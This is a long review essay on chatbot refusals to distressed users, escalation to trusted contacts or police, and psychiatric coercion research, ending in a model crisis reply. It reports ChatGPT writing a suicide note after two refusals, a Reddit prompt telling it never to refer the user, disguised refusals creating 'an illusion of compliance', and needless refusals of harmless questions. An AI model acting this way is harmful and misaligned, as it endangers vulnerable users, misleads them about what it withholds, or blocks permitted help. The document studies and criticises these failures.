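Tang and colleagues surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, mostly clinicians. They then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals.

In the survey, people read accounts of refusals and rated the psychological effect on a seven-point scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful. Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the neutral midpoint of 4. The two groups together rated the long-term effect higher (4.07) than the effect in the first few hours (3.49).

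These averages are weak evidence. Individual ratings varied so widely that the gap between users and professionals could easily be due to chance. Only 13 of the 32 users had been refused while seeking support, and the accounts came from news stories and Reddit, where people mostly describe bad experiences. The long-term ratings were guesses about how someone else would feel, because Tang and colleagues didn't follow anyone over time.

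The interviews are more informative, but they included so few users that they can show only what can go wrong. Tang and colleagues divide the users' accounts into five phases, the first of which comes before any refusal.

**Expectations.** One man had read newspaper articles about people befriending chatbots and heard from friends about their wonderful conversations with ChatGPT. When it declined to discuss something, he was furious, because he thought a friend was "supposed to talk to me about everything". Users and professionals both wanted chatbots to explain their limits early. One therapist compared this with telling every new patient that she must act if she thinks they are going to kill themselves. Another professional suggested listing the signs that the chatbot has started to do harm, like the side effects on a medicine label. This would be easy to try, though someone who first opens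 the app in a crisis is unlikely to read it.

**Being misread.** Another man mentioned that one drink now made him tired, though several hadn't when he was young. The chatbot replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He no longer felt that it was on his side and began to wonder who might use what he had told it. A woman asked about the ritual use of a prayer, and the chatbot told her it couldn't break curses for her.

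Users wanted the chatbot to ask what they meant before refusing. Asking would probably have cleared things up in both of these cases, and it would have risked nothing because neither person wanted anything dangerous. One professional said she judges suicide risk by asking whether the person has a plan, intends to carry it out, and has the means and access to do so. The answers show how urgently someone needs help, so they are useful even if the chatbot will never reveal a lethal dose.

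**The wording of the refusal.** A user who manages a disability said that the first refusals she received made her feel ashamed, as if the chatbot were blaming her. Users also described a warm companion suddenly becoming impersonal. This may be partly because a separate filter or a different model can take over in the middle of a conversation.

Users preferred refusals that cited the system's own limitations. The same woman liked a line from the companion app Replika: "Sorry, I'm still learning how to talk about this topic." The line is kind, but it would be false if the chatbot knew the answer and had decided to withhold it. Another user suggested that the chatbot say it can make mistakes and doesn't want them to hurt her. That would be a true reason for caution about a medical symptom, but a poor reason for refusing to name a lethal dose, because a correct answer could kill her.

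A chatbot can refuse without blaming the user or inventing an excuse. The true reason for refusing the woman with the tablets is that she might kill herself, and giving that reason doesn't suggest she did something wrong by asking.

Many refusals end by recommending professional help. The man who had noticed that he tired after one drink found this insulting because he already knew that doctors existed. The woman with a disability was wary of the 988 crisis line because she feared a visit from the police. Suggestions to take a walk outside also upset her because they ignored her physical limits.

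Professionals mostly defended referrals, even clumsy ones, because they thought it too risky to let a chatbot handle a crisis. The man who had been angry with ChatGPT later decided that it had done "the right thing" by telling him to get help, and he wished he had listened sooner. But he lived ten minutes from a hospital and a crisis centre, and he recognised that he was lucky. How well chatbots make referrals is a separate question, and the answer depends on the services a person can reach.

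Some people later accepted a refusal, but only partly. One decided that the chatbot was "just a machine trying to be safe" but still felt that nobody could help him. The woman who had asked about the prayer switched to Gemini, Google's chatbot. Professionals felt that a way to repair the relationship was missing. One said that her clients are often angry when she acts on a suicide risk, but that she can then work to regain their trust.

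Another professional proposed that a chatbot follow up by asking which services the person had called, reasoning that people don't like to disappoint someone they have a relationship with. Following up is sensible, but this version relies on guilt, rather like the companion apps that implied a user's goodbye would hurt the chatbot. The chatbot could ask the same question and make clear that "nobody yet" is an acceptable answer.

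These complaints fit the procedural justice research closely. People who feel misread think the chatbot hasn't considered what they said, and people who feel blamed think it has shown them no respect. A sudden change of voice makes the chatbot's earlier warmth look insincere, and a stock referral suggests that it made no effort. But none of these people got what they wanted, and interviews can't show how much of their anger was about the way the chatbot refused and how much was about the refusal itself.

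### Disguised refusals

The best-rated alternative to a full answer in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues was the vague one, which they describe as creating "an illusion of compliance". The woman with a disability had received similar responses and disliked them. She said that soft refusals could feel gentler to newcomers, but that after a while she recognised the standard phrases buried in paragraphs that seemed to continue the conversation. She called such a refusal "camouflaged" and said it "pollutes the voice" of the chatbot meant to support her. She preferred hard refusals, even though they had made her feel ashamed, because she knew when one was happening.

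One woman's preference can't outweigh the ratings of 480 people, but the two may be compatible. The volunteers saw each kind of refusal once, from a chatbot they would never use again, while she had used chatbots long enough to learn what the vague replies meant. A disguised refusal may therefore work well until the user recognizes it, after which she may start to doubt the chatbot's other answers. Nahar and colleagues studied repeated refusals, but theirs were all explicit, so their results can't show whether this happens with disguised ones.

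People rated the vague answer as slightly more transparent than the refusal that openly gave a reason (4.41 against 4.25). The difference is small, but a reply written to hide what it leaves out should score much lower than one that admits to refusing. The vague answer gave participants no sign that anything was missing, so they couldn't take the omission into account. A company that measured openness by asking users would therefore reward replies that hide their omissions well.

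A disguised refusal also keeps users from correcting a chatbot's mistake. If the chatbot wrongly avoids the woman's question about eviction by saying that timelines vary, she may conclude that nobody could be more precise. If it refused openly, she would at least know to ask someone else.

The danger with the tablets is different, because a vague reply about how overdoses depend on many things could make her think the chatbot would discuss the subject if she asked more precisely. She might also take a general remark as a hint about what is safe. A clear statement that the chatbot won't help with this protects her better, even if she likes it less.

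### Partial help with a label

A chatbot can be open about a refusal and still offer most of what people like about a vague answer. It can say what it is leaving out and why, then help properly with the rest. For example, if someone asks about a medicine, it might explain what the medicine is for and when to call a doctor, and say that it won't discuss overdose amounts because of what the person wrote earlier. A nurse would then know to look up the amount elsewhere, and someone the chatbot had misunderstood could say so.

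It isn't known how much labelling partial help would lower satisfaction, because the vague answer that Zheng and colleagues tested both gave people more information about their question than the other refusals did and avoided saying no. Either difference could explain its high ratings. The closest they came to testing labelled partial help was redirection, which openly declined and then offered material on a related topic. Since it didn't offer the safe part of the answer, its low rating doesn't show that people dislike the label.

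Researchers could test these two explanations by adding one sentence to half of the vague answers, saying what the chatbot has left out and why. If average satisfaction with those answers stayed near 4.1, people must have been responding to the information, and openness would barely lower satisfaction. If it fell to around 2.8, the average for open refusals, people liked the vague answers mainly because they didn't recognise them as refusals. A company should add the sentence in either case, since satisfaction that disappears once people know what happened is a poor basis for trust.

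OpenAI's training method, safe completion, is a partial solution. Earlier models learned to judge whether a request was acceptable, then either answered it in full or refused. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of how this could fail. An older OpenAI model, o3, fully answered a technical question about igniting a material used in fireworks but flatly refused a request for the same details in slightly more suspicious wording. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced in GPT-5, focuses more on whether the answer is safe and less on what the user seems to intend.

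During training, one score *s* measures how safe a reply is and another score *h* measures how helpful it is, both from 0 to 1. The model's reward is the two multiplied together:

*r* = *h* × *s*

A dangerous reply with *s* = 0 gets no reward, however helpful it is. In an invented example with two perfectly safe replies, a bare refusal with a helpfulness of 0.2 would get a reward of 0.2, while one that included an explanation and help with the rest of the request might get 0.7. Training would push the model towards the fuller reply.

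The helpfulness score rewards "transparent, well-reasoned refusals" as well as doing what the user asked. This encourages openness but doesn't guarantee it, because a single score covers every kind of helpfulness and a vague answer that reads well might also score highly. OpenAI also teaches the model a separate format for each situation. When the model can't safely help at all, it should decline, briefly explain why and suggest alternatives. When it can help in part, it should give safe, high-level guidance, but the description of this format doesn't require it to say what it has left out.

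In the paper's main example, a question about fireworks, GPT-5 begins by listing the details it won't provide and explains that they could enable harmful or unsafe use. It then points to safety standards and offers to draft a checklist of questions for the supplier. Openly labelled partial help like this is probably a better example for chatbots to follow than the vague answer that people rated so highly.

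OpenAI found that safe completion made replies more helpful and the remaining safety failures less severe. But the paper's list of test topics covers wrongdoing, erotic content, hate speech and private data, and doesn't mention self-harm. The scores came from AI graders and human reviewers, not from the users who made the requests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* does use self-harm instructions as an example of a harmful instruction, and says that some categories of request "require refusal or safe completion".

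One rule in the paper would be dangerous if a company extended it to self-harm. The rule is that when a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, such as wanting to blow up a building, the model should disengage and politely refuse even general information it could otherwise give. That makes sense for a bomber, but when the woman with the tablets clearly states her intent, that is the strongest reason to keep talking with her.

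Other training methods can also combine labels with help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a way to adjust a model's internal activity while it writes a reply. The stated aim is to keep the refusal and add an explanation and constructive alternatives, rather than replace the refusal with safe material. So there seems to be no technical reason a chatbot must choose between a cold refusal and a disguised one.

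### The missing evidence on what people do next

No published study seems to have measured how distressed people are after a chatbot refuses them, or whether they then seek help. Recent research has examined several related questions.

Ni and Yang (2025) argue in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* that a chatbot can cause psychological harm by suddenly switching from a supportive conversation to a scripted disclaimer, and that this may in turn raise the risk of physical harm. They call this "abrupt refusal secondary harm". The paper draws on users' descriptions of feeling rejected to develop the concept, but doesn't measure how often the harm occurs or how serious it is.

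*Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) studied people who had turned to a chatbot during a mental health crisis. A significant number said they took a positive step afterwards, such as getting support from peers, so talking to a chatbot doesn't always replace talking to people. The researchers regard turning to a chatbot as a form of seeking help in its own right. But the study wasn't about refusals, and it could include only people who had survived the crisis and were willing to describe it.

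*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines the reverse case, in which the user refuses the chatbot. A scripted user with suicidal thoughts turns down the chatbot's suggestions of outside help up to ten times, with lines such as "I'd rather just keep talking to you", then changes the subject to medieval history. This is a good way to find out how long a chatbot keeps recommending help, and it puts nobody at risk. But because the user is scripted, the test can't show whether the tenth recommendation persuades a real person or drives them away.

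Researchers could begin to fill the gap by studying people who are upset but not suicidal. With their consent, a chatbot could decline a minor request, such as writing an angry message, in a randomly chosen style. The researchers would measure how distressed people were before the refusal, just after it and the next day, and ask whom they had talked to in the meantime. The next-day measurement would be essential, because the man who came to think ChatGPT had been right to send him for help would have given it a terrible rating that night.

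## Bringing in other people: referral, trusted contacts and emergency services

A referral leaves the next step to the person in distress. One user whom Tang and colleagues interviewed agreed with ChatGPT's advice only later, but someone who has just swallowed a bottle of tablets may not have time to reconsider.

The strongest reason for escalation is that other people can give the in-person help that a chatbot can't. They can sit with the woman who asked about her tablets, take the tablets out of the house or drive her to a hospital. But they need to know she is in danger, and she may have told nobody except the chatbot.

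But the company has only her words to go on. It can't see her, may not know where she lives and could mistake a novelist's draft for a plan, in which case it would disclose private information needlessly. Even if it is right, armed police may arrive, and their visit may end in a forced stay in hospital. The most serious objection is that people who fear all this will stop telling the chatbot how they feel, which would leave the company with nothing to act on.

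### Sophie Rottenberg and "Harry"

NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes a death that both sides can cite as support. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, in autumn 2024 as her mental health got worse. Her father is a psychologist who studies depression, and she had a therapist and a close friend. None of them knew she was suicidal when she took her own life in early February 2025.

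Months later, the friend found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT on Rottenberg's laptop. Rottenberg had used a prompt from Reddit to make it act as a therapist called Harry. According to WKBW, a Buffalo television station, the prompt included instructions not to refer her to professionals and to keep everything private.

ChatGPT recommended therapy and the 988 crisis line to the daughter of journalist Laura Reiley, but it isn't clear whether the daughter ever called. Reiley thinks her daughter ignored the advice because it came as a long list of bullet points. ChatGPT twice refused to write the daughter's suicide note, then wrote it the third time she asked.

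Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter would have shown more of her distress to people who could help. In an interview with Crisis Now, she discussed whether ChatGPT should have alerted someone who could have intervened. Her daughter's case seems a very strong candidate for escalation, because a short message would have reached people who loved her and knew what to do.

But Rottenberg had asked for secrecy, and Reiley now sees how ashamed Rottenberg was of falling apart. If ChatGPT had warned her that it would report suicidal thoughts, she might have told her parents herself, or told nobody. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot should have explored why Rottenberg didn't want to confide in her therapist and helped her find a way to do it, which a chatbot could do without breaking any confidence.

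### What OpenAI and Anthropic do now

OpenAI has since introduced Trusted Contact, which lets it alert a friend whom the user has named and who has accepted the role. If the user writes about suicide, ChatGPT tells her that OpenAI may notify her friend, encourages her to contact the friend first and suggests ways to start the conversation. A small team of reviewers then decides whether to send a notice. The notice gives the reason only in general terms and includes a request to check in with her.

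OpenAI's trusted contact feature is close to what procedural justice researchers would recommend, because the user chooses who will know and has a chance to speak first. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that it was a small step in the right direction. She pointed out that someone can use another account with no contact, and that a friend who declines the invitation could add to the user's distress. She would rather see a trained person join the conversation. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave NPR no figures.

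Parents who link their account to a teenager's can also get an alert when OpenAI's systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. For adults, the company's published grounds for contacting the police are an imminent and credible risk to other people. In August 2025, it said it wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

| Step | Who makes contact | Who learns of the distress | What the user controls |
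|---|---|---|---|
| Helpline number | The user | Nobody, unless she calls | Everything |
| Trusted contact | OpenAI, after human review | Someone she chose | Whether to sign up and whom to name |
| Parental alert | OpenAI, after human review | A linked parent | Very little once the accounts are linked |
| Report to police | OpenAI, after human review | The police | Nothing |

Anthropic's published approach to self-harm is mostly limited to referral, the first row of the table. The company doesn't allow users under 18, and it doesn't seem to offer anything like a trusted contact.

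Human review is hard to provide for this many people. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, which would be 1.35 million people if it has 900 million users. Spending ten minutes on each person would take 225,000 hours a week, or more than 5,600 full-time staff. A small team can read only a fraction of these conversations, so software largely determines which ones get human review.

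### What state laws require

Crisis-protocol laws require less than OpenAI already does. Moen (2026), in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a page published by the mental health app Veisund, counts two state laws that require crisis protocols. New York's law, in force since November 2025, requires operators of AI companions to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to a crisis service. California's law, which also requires break reminders for children, bars companies from running a companion chatbot unless they have and publish a protocol on suicidal content that includes referral to a crisis service.

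Neither law requires a company to contact a friend, a parent or an ambulance service. A company could comply fully with both and still be the only one that knew about Rottenberg. Lawyers could also dispute whether the laws cover a general assistant such as ChatGPT, since legislators wrote them with companion apps in mind. Other states are looking at the subject. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report from JCOTS, a technology commission of the Virginia legislature, makes recommendations about companionship and minors.

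From July 2027, California will also require operators to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. These reports will show how often chatbots displayed a crisis line's phone number, but not how many people called it.

### The account OpenAI closed before Tumbler Ridge

Over several days in June 2025, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, described violent scenarios involving guns to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged them, and OpenAI banned her account. Briefly's *Family of Tumbler Ridge shooting victim sues OpenAI*, which carries Guardian text, reports that OpenAI didn't notify the Canadian authorities because it saw no credible or imminent planning. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed eight people at her home and at a school in the town of Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. OpenAI contacted the police after the attack. It has said it considered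 alerting them earlier, The Associated Press (2026) reported.

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI in April. They allege that its safety experts had judged the account a credible risk of gun violence and that the company overruled them (Tech Newsday, *OpenAI sued over failure to report threat before deadly B.C. shooting*, 2026). People who were at the school filed 30 more complaints on 2 September (Bond, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, NPR, 2026). British Columbia then sued in California (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

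The main dispute is over what people at OpenAI concluded in June 2025, and internal documents could help settle it. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to produce some internal documents for a separate investigation. In October OpenAI asked the province's Supreme Court to review that order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). No court seems to have ruled yet on whether OpenAI had a duty to warn anyone.

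Whatever the courts decide, the ban took away the user's account without bringing in anyone who could find out whether the user was dangerous. A company that thinks a person is too dangerous to keep as a customer should at least have to write down why it isn't telling anyone else.

The decision is easy to criticize in hindsight, though. Judging it fairly requires knowing how many other users wrote similar things that summer and never hurt anybody, because a rule that sent the police to this user would also have sent them to many of those people. The case is also a poor guide to handling suicide risk. The eight victims had no say in what the attacker told ChatGPT, and protecting other people is a much better reason to override a user's privacy than the user's own safety is.

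### How well chatbots refer people

Most distressed users will receive only a referral, so its quality matters a great deal. In October 2026, TIME covered new research on this under the headline *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026). The study is more encouraging than the headline in one respect and more worrying in another.

In *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models for Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages in 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. The user sends one message in 299 of these conversations and three in nearly all the rest. For each conversation, the clinicians also settled on a list of things a good reply should do, weighted by importance. An AI model drafted most of these lists, but the clinicians reworded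 88.5% of the draft items and added many of their own.

Three AI judges then marked each model's final reply against the list. On a test sample, their majority verdicts agreed with individual clinicians slightly more than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.73 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). The best model met 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%.

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best result by any model |
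|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Point to suitable resources | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |

The models were much better at avoiding harm than at doing something useful. The median model gave a safety disclaimer only 8.3% of the time, but this low rate may matter less because the drafting software had put a disclaimer on every list.

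The most widely reported result is that in 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it then missed at least one resource or safety step that the clinicians had asked for. The rate was 15.9% for the strongest model and 69.6% for the weakest.

Voss (2026), in *35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions*, wrongly takes this to mean that the models didn't direct those users to a hotline. Rein and colleagues checked 200 of the failures, and 94.5% of them offered some route to human help. More than three quarters named a crisis line or an emergency service. If that sample is typical, the models offered no human help in about 2% of the crises they recognised (5.5% of 35.3%). Far more often, the help they suggested was incomplete or too general for the situation.

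More worryingly, the models scored about the same when the user was already acting on self-harm (71.9%) as when the user was planning it (70.0%). One company's service returned no reply in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a content filter. This happened in 34.2% of conversations that followed an escalating pattern but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide, so agitated users would have been left without a reply far more often than users with a suicide plan.

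The scores also favour long replies, because a longer reply can cover more of the scored items. The top model typically wrote 747 words, compared with 320 for the median model, and fell to seventh place after an adjustment for length. Reiley's explanation of why her daughter ignored ChatGPT's advice is a good reason to distrust this part of the scoring. One phone number and an offer to help decide what to say may help a person in crisis more than a complete safety plan.

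Rein and colleagues also asked the models to compare their own failed replies with better ones. Most of the lost marks were for items on which a model could identify the better reply when told what to look for, but didn't choose it when asked which reply to send. When resources were missing, the models' explanations justified the omission 39% of the time. Developers can therefore probably improve referrals through training, but they would first have to decide whether the clinicians or the models are right about when a phone number helps.

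Chatbots did worse in two other tests cited by Moen. In one, none of 29 mental health chatbots met a full standard for responding to a crisis. In the other, a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases of suicidal thinking.

All these tests stop at the chatbot's reply, so a chatbot could do well on them by giving the right number every time without helping anyone. According to Voss, Kelly Zuromski of Crisis Text Line, a charity that counsels people by text message, has noted that it is uncertain who follows through on a referral.

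### What makes psychiatric patients feel coerced

Researchers know more about what happens when other people do step in. Psychiatric admission is the closest parallel to escalation that they have studied, because there too family, doctors or police intervene when someone is in crisis, with or without that person's consent.

Lidz, Hoge and colleagues (1995), in *Perceived coercion in mental hospital admission*, interviewed 157 patients at a Virginia state hospital and a Pennsylvania community hospital within 48 hours of their arrival. A court or doctor had committed 42% of them against their will. Patients' sense of coercion was most closely tied to their legal status and to whether they thought others had respectfully included them in a fair decision. Only their view of how the decision was made was related to perceived coercion at both hospitals and among both voluntary and involuntary patients.

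Patients' own reports can't establish what other people did. In a later study of 171 admissions, researchers also interviewed the admitting clinician and usually a relative or friend, read the medical records and worked out the most plausible version of events. About half the patients had faced orders, threats, a show of force, legal force or physical force. Each of these was associated with feeling more coerced. Persuasion was the most common pressure, and it didn't make patients feel coerced.

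At the Pennsylvania hospital in that study, people almost never used threats or force without first trying persuasion, making offers or asking what the patient wanted, while people at the Virginia hospital often skipped this step. This suggests that crises don't inevitably lead to force, and that local habits partly determine how soon people use it.

In *How do decision making and fairness mediate the relationship between involuntary hospitalisation*, Morandi, Silva and colleagues (2024) surveyed 230 patients in six Swiss hospitals. Involuntary patients felt more coerced on admission than voluntary patients. Considered alone, their lower involvement in decisions statistically accounted for about 42% of the difference, while perceived fairness accounted for about 17%. Fairness mattered more later in the stay. If the same holds for escalation, giving the person some part in the decision matters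 most at the moment of contact, and a kind tone is a weaker substitute.

*Factors Associated with Perceived Coercion in Adults Receiving Psychiatric Care* (Lessard-Deschênes, Pariseau-Legault and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 143 publications, including both of the American studies. Legal status and relationships with staff were most consistently linked to perceived coercion, while results for age, sex and diagnosis were inconsistent. The reviewers did not grade the quality of the studies, so a consistent link could reflect a weakness that many of them share.

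### Does feeling coerced do any harm?

Feeling coerced would matter more if it also slowed people's recovery. In *Coerced Hospital Admission and Symptom Change*, Kallert, Katsakou and colleagues (2011) followed 2,326 involuntary patients and 764 voluntary patients who felt coerced, in 11 European countries. The voluntary group improved slightly less. After a month, their symptom scores were about 1.5 points worse than those of involuntary patients who felt coerced, after adjusting for other differences. At three months the gap was about 1.1 points and could have been due to chance. Both gaps are small compared with the whole sample's average improvement of nearly 12 points in the first month.

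This finding doesn't show that feeling coerced is bad for patients, though people sometimes cite it as evidence of that. The study had no voluntary patients who didn't feel coerced, and among the involuntary patients, those who felt little coercion did no better than those who felt a lot. Perhaps being pressured into a supposedly voluntary admission is worse than being openly ordered into one, or perhaps the voluntary patients who felt coerced had problems that a hospital was less able to treat.

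Nearly all this research is correlational, because nobody can ethically assign people in crisis to respectful or disrespectful admissions. Patients who fight an admission are more likely to have force used on them, and also more likely to call the process unfair. Someone in a very low mood may answer every question harshly. The usual coercion scale also measures how much influence and control patients had, while the fairness questions cover whether others included them in the decision, so the two are bound to be related. The study of 171 admissions is stronger because coders judged what had happened, though they still relied heavily on the patients' accounts.

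The closest thing to an experiment is a study of involuntary hospitalisation itself, *A Danger to Self and Others* (Emanuel, Welle and Bolotnyy, 2025). It used records from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where some doctors order involuntary stays much more readily than others and patients are assigned to doctors largely by chance. Comparing these doctors' patients therefore comes close to comparing similar people who did and didn't go to hospital. According to MindSite News' *In Pittsburgh, Involuntary Psych Hospitalizations Do More Harm Than Good* (2025), hospitalisation nearly doubled both the risk of dying by suicide or overdose in the following months and the risk of being charged with a violent crime.

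The researchers explain in Liberty Street Economics (2025), the New York Fed's blog, that this finding applies only to patients on whom doctors might disagree, about 43% of those evaluated, and so not to the clearest emergencies. The method also assumes that stricter doctors don't differ in other ways that affect patients, such as what they prescribe. The writer Freddie deBoer, in *The New York Fed's New Involuntary Commitment Paper is Methodologically Shaky*, thinks the flaws are serious enough for a retraction.

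Even so, the study casts doubt on whether sending emergency services to a distressed user is the safe choice for a company. If a forced hospital stay can harm people whom a doctor has examined in person, it can presumably also harm people whom a reviewer has judged from a few screens of text.

*A qualitative meta-synthesis of service users' and carers' experiences of assessment and involuntary admission* (Bartl, Stuart and colleagues, 2024) reviews 24 interview-based studies. Many patients described lasting damage to their self-worth, while fewer described relief or a chance to get help at last. One former patient quoted in the review understood afterwards why detention had been necessary, but not why it had been "such a needlessly unpleasant experience".

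### Crisis lines that send help without consent

The 988 crisis line network's safety policy tells counsellors to work with the caller first and use the least invasive option. If a caller is at imminent risk and can't or won't take part in staying safe, the counsellor must send emergency services anyway. The network has said that under 2% of contacts involve emergency services, sometimes with the caller's agreement.

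The share is much higher among people in the most danger. A 2016 study by Madelyn Gould and colleagues examined 491 calls to the line's predecessor in which counsellors judged the caller to be at imminent risk. The counsellors got callers to help keep themselves safe in 76% of the calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about 25%. It is encouraging that trained people won cooperation so often at this level of risk. The study didn't establish which callers would have survived without emergency services.

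Whether fear of a rescue stops people from calling is harder to measure, because people who don't call don't appear in a crisis line's records. Some people do feel this fear, such as the woman with a disability who was wary of 988. *Feeling coerced during voluntary and involuntary psychiatric hospitalisation* (Silva, Bachelard et al., 2023) describes a "coercive shadow", in which patients agree to treatment because they expect force if they refuse.

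Some of the best evidence on involuntary admission comes from people who have experienced it. In one of the studies that Bartl and colleagues review, Nev Jones and colleagues interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 in Florida about how a first involuntary admission had affected their later care. Many trusted services less afterwards, and some hid suicidal feelings even from clinicians they still saw. Forty interviews can't show how common this is, but they do show that an involuntary admission can make it harder to help someone the next time they are in danger.

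Escalation could help fewer people than referral if it deters people from confiding. Suppose, as an invented example, that 1,000 people at serious risk confide in a chatbot. If it only refers them, 20% get help, or 200 people. If the company escalates by contacting someone for each of them, 30% get help, or 300 people. But if the policy becomes known and 400 of them stop confiding, escalation helps 30% of the remaining 600, or 180 people. With these figures, escalation helps more people than referral only if fewer than a third stop confiding.

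Nobody knows the real figures for chatbots. A company could start to estimate them by giving a random half of ordinary new users a detailed explanation of its escalation policy and the other half a brief one, then comparing how many in each group later mention low mood. It shouldn't withhold the policy from anybody, and it would have to watch for signs that the detailed explanation was discouraging people from saying how they feel.

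### Limits, choices and the least force that will do

A chatbot could warn users about its policy on involving other people, much as one therapist in Tang and colleagues' study warns new patients. The warning could be two sentences long and appear when someone first mentions being in distress, since few people read the terms of service. Some people might stop talking as a result. Keeping the policy quiet would avoid that only until an unexpected visit to a user's home made the news, and users would then have reason to suspect every sympathetic reply. No trial has tested such warnings with chatbots, but they would at least let people decide what to disclose.

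When the company decides to involve someone, it should normally tell the user first and let her make whatever choices remain. She might prefer her sister to her mother, or want to make the call herself while the chatbot helps her with the first sentence. The American and Swiss studies both suggest that this kind of involvement matters even when the patient doesn't control the main decision. Their evidence is only correlational, but offering a choice of whom to call takes little effort. It may also lead to a better choice, because the obvious contact could be the person she is afraid of, and the company has no way of knowing that.

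Sometimes it would be dangerous to tell the user before contacting emergency services. Someone planning a shooting might act sooner if he learned that the police were coming. A suicidal person might also act sooner, or leave the house. The company should then explain its decision afterwards, and someone who wasn't involved in making that decision should review it.

Choosing the least forceful step that will work is the best supported of these recommendations. Patients felt coerced by force but not by persuasion, and the Allegheny County results suggest that a forced hospital stay can itself be dangerous. While the woman is still holding her tablets and answering messages, a friend on the phone may be enough. If she has swallowed them, the least forceful step that will work is an ambulance, whether or not she wants one, and there is no need to try every other row of the table first. Under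 OpenAI's published rules, an adult in her position who threatens nobody else and has named no trusted contact would apparently have to call the ambulance herself.

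## One conversation worked through: a refusal, an ending and an escalation

The woman who is behind on her rent first asked about eviction and is now asking for information she could use to kill herself. The chatbot has to refuse. Depending on what she writes next, it may also have to decide whether to close the chat and how to tell her that someone else may learn she is in danger.

The dialogue below is the author's illustration, and nobody has tested it on people in distress. Each recommendation is labelled with its strongest support: trials, correlations, interviews or judgement. The "interviews" label also covers surveys in which people describe their own experience. The "judgement" label also covers the written rules of crisis services, which draw more on long practice than on experiments.

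### Refusing the request

A flat refusal might read: "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. If you are in crisis, please call 988." This does the minimum by withholding the information and giving her a number. But "can't" obscures the company's choice to train the model to decline. She also doesn't know whether "that" includes the eviction, and the number at the end reads like a goodbye. A clinician interviewed by Tang and colleagues thought a bare crisis number could make people feel that "the AI is hanging up on them".

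A better reply might go like this:

| What the chatbot writes | What the line does | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| "You've lost your job, you're behind on the rent, and now you're asking about ending your life." | Acknowledges what she has said, using her own facts | Correlations |
| "I won't answer that, because it could help you die." | Refuses once and gives the true reason | Trials, mostly with harmless requests |
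| "You haven't done anything wrong by asking." | Stops the reason from sounding like blame | Interviews |
| "Have you done anything to hurt yourself today, or do you think you might tonight?" | Finds out how urgent the danger is | Trials on whether asking does harm, judgement on the wording |
| "If you're in the US, you can call or text 988 now, and I can help you with the first sentence." | Offers safe help and makes it easier to start | Interviews |
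| "We can keep talking, and I'll still help with the eviction." | Keeps the door open and limits the refusal to one question | Interviews |

The whole reply is about 80 words long, roughly a quarter of what the median model wrote in Scale AI's test of crisis replies.

Research on American crisis lines supports acknowledging her situation. Researchers listened in on calls and found that callers became less sad and hopeless, and hung up less often, when helpers showed empathy and respect. *Policy for Helping Callers at Imminent Risk of Suicide* (2010), from the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (now 988), summarises their findings. Some of the link may exist because calm callers are easier to treat with empathy.

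The question about tonight follows crisis-line practice. 988 Lifeline's *Lifeline Suicide Safety Policy (2024) Supplemental Guide* (2024) requires counsellors to ask everyone about recent thoughts of suicide and about any action they have taken that day. In a text chat, they should ask within about five to seven messages. The woman has already answered the question about thoughts by making her request, so the chatbot only has to ask what she has done and what she might do.

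*Suicide Calls* (Momtazian and McCarthy, 2024), guidance for the student-run listening services called Nightlines, cites several studies in which asking about suicide did not increase the risk, including a randomised trial of screening programmes for young people. These studies are evidence against some people's worry that asking could put the idea in someone's head. None tested a chatbot, but it is hard to see why the same question would be more dangerous from one.

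In its November system prompt, Anthropic nevertheless tells Claude to avoid safety assessment questions. This instruction seems to counter the models' default behavior. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* tested 17 chatbots without system prompts, and the four Claude models asked about safety in nearly every reply after the user turned down outside help.

Her meaning is clear, so the chatbot shouldn't ask why she wants the information. When a user's meaning is unclear, the chatbot should check it before refusing anything (interviews). One user told Tang and colleagues that he would accept something like "It seems like you're saying x. Am I right?" If she argues, the chatbot can tell her once that the refusal is final but that her answers will shape its other suggestions. The 1990 workload experiment supports being this open (trials, with little at stake).

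### How her answer changes the reply

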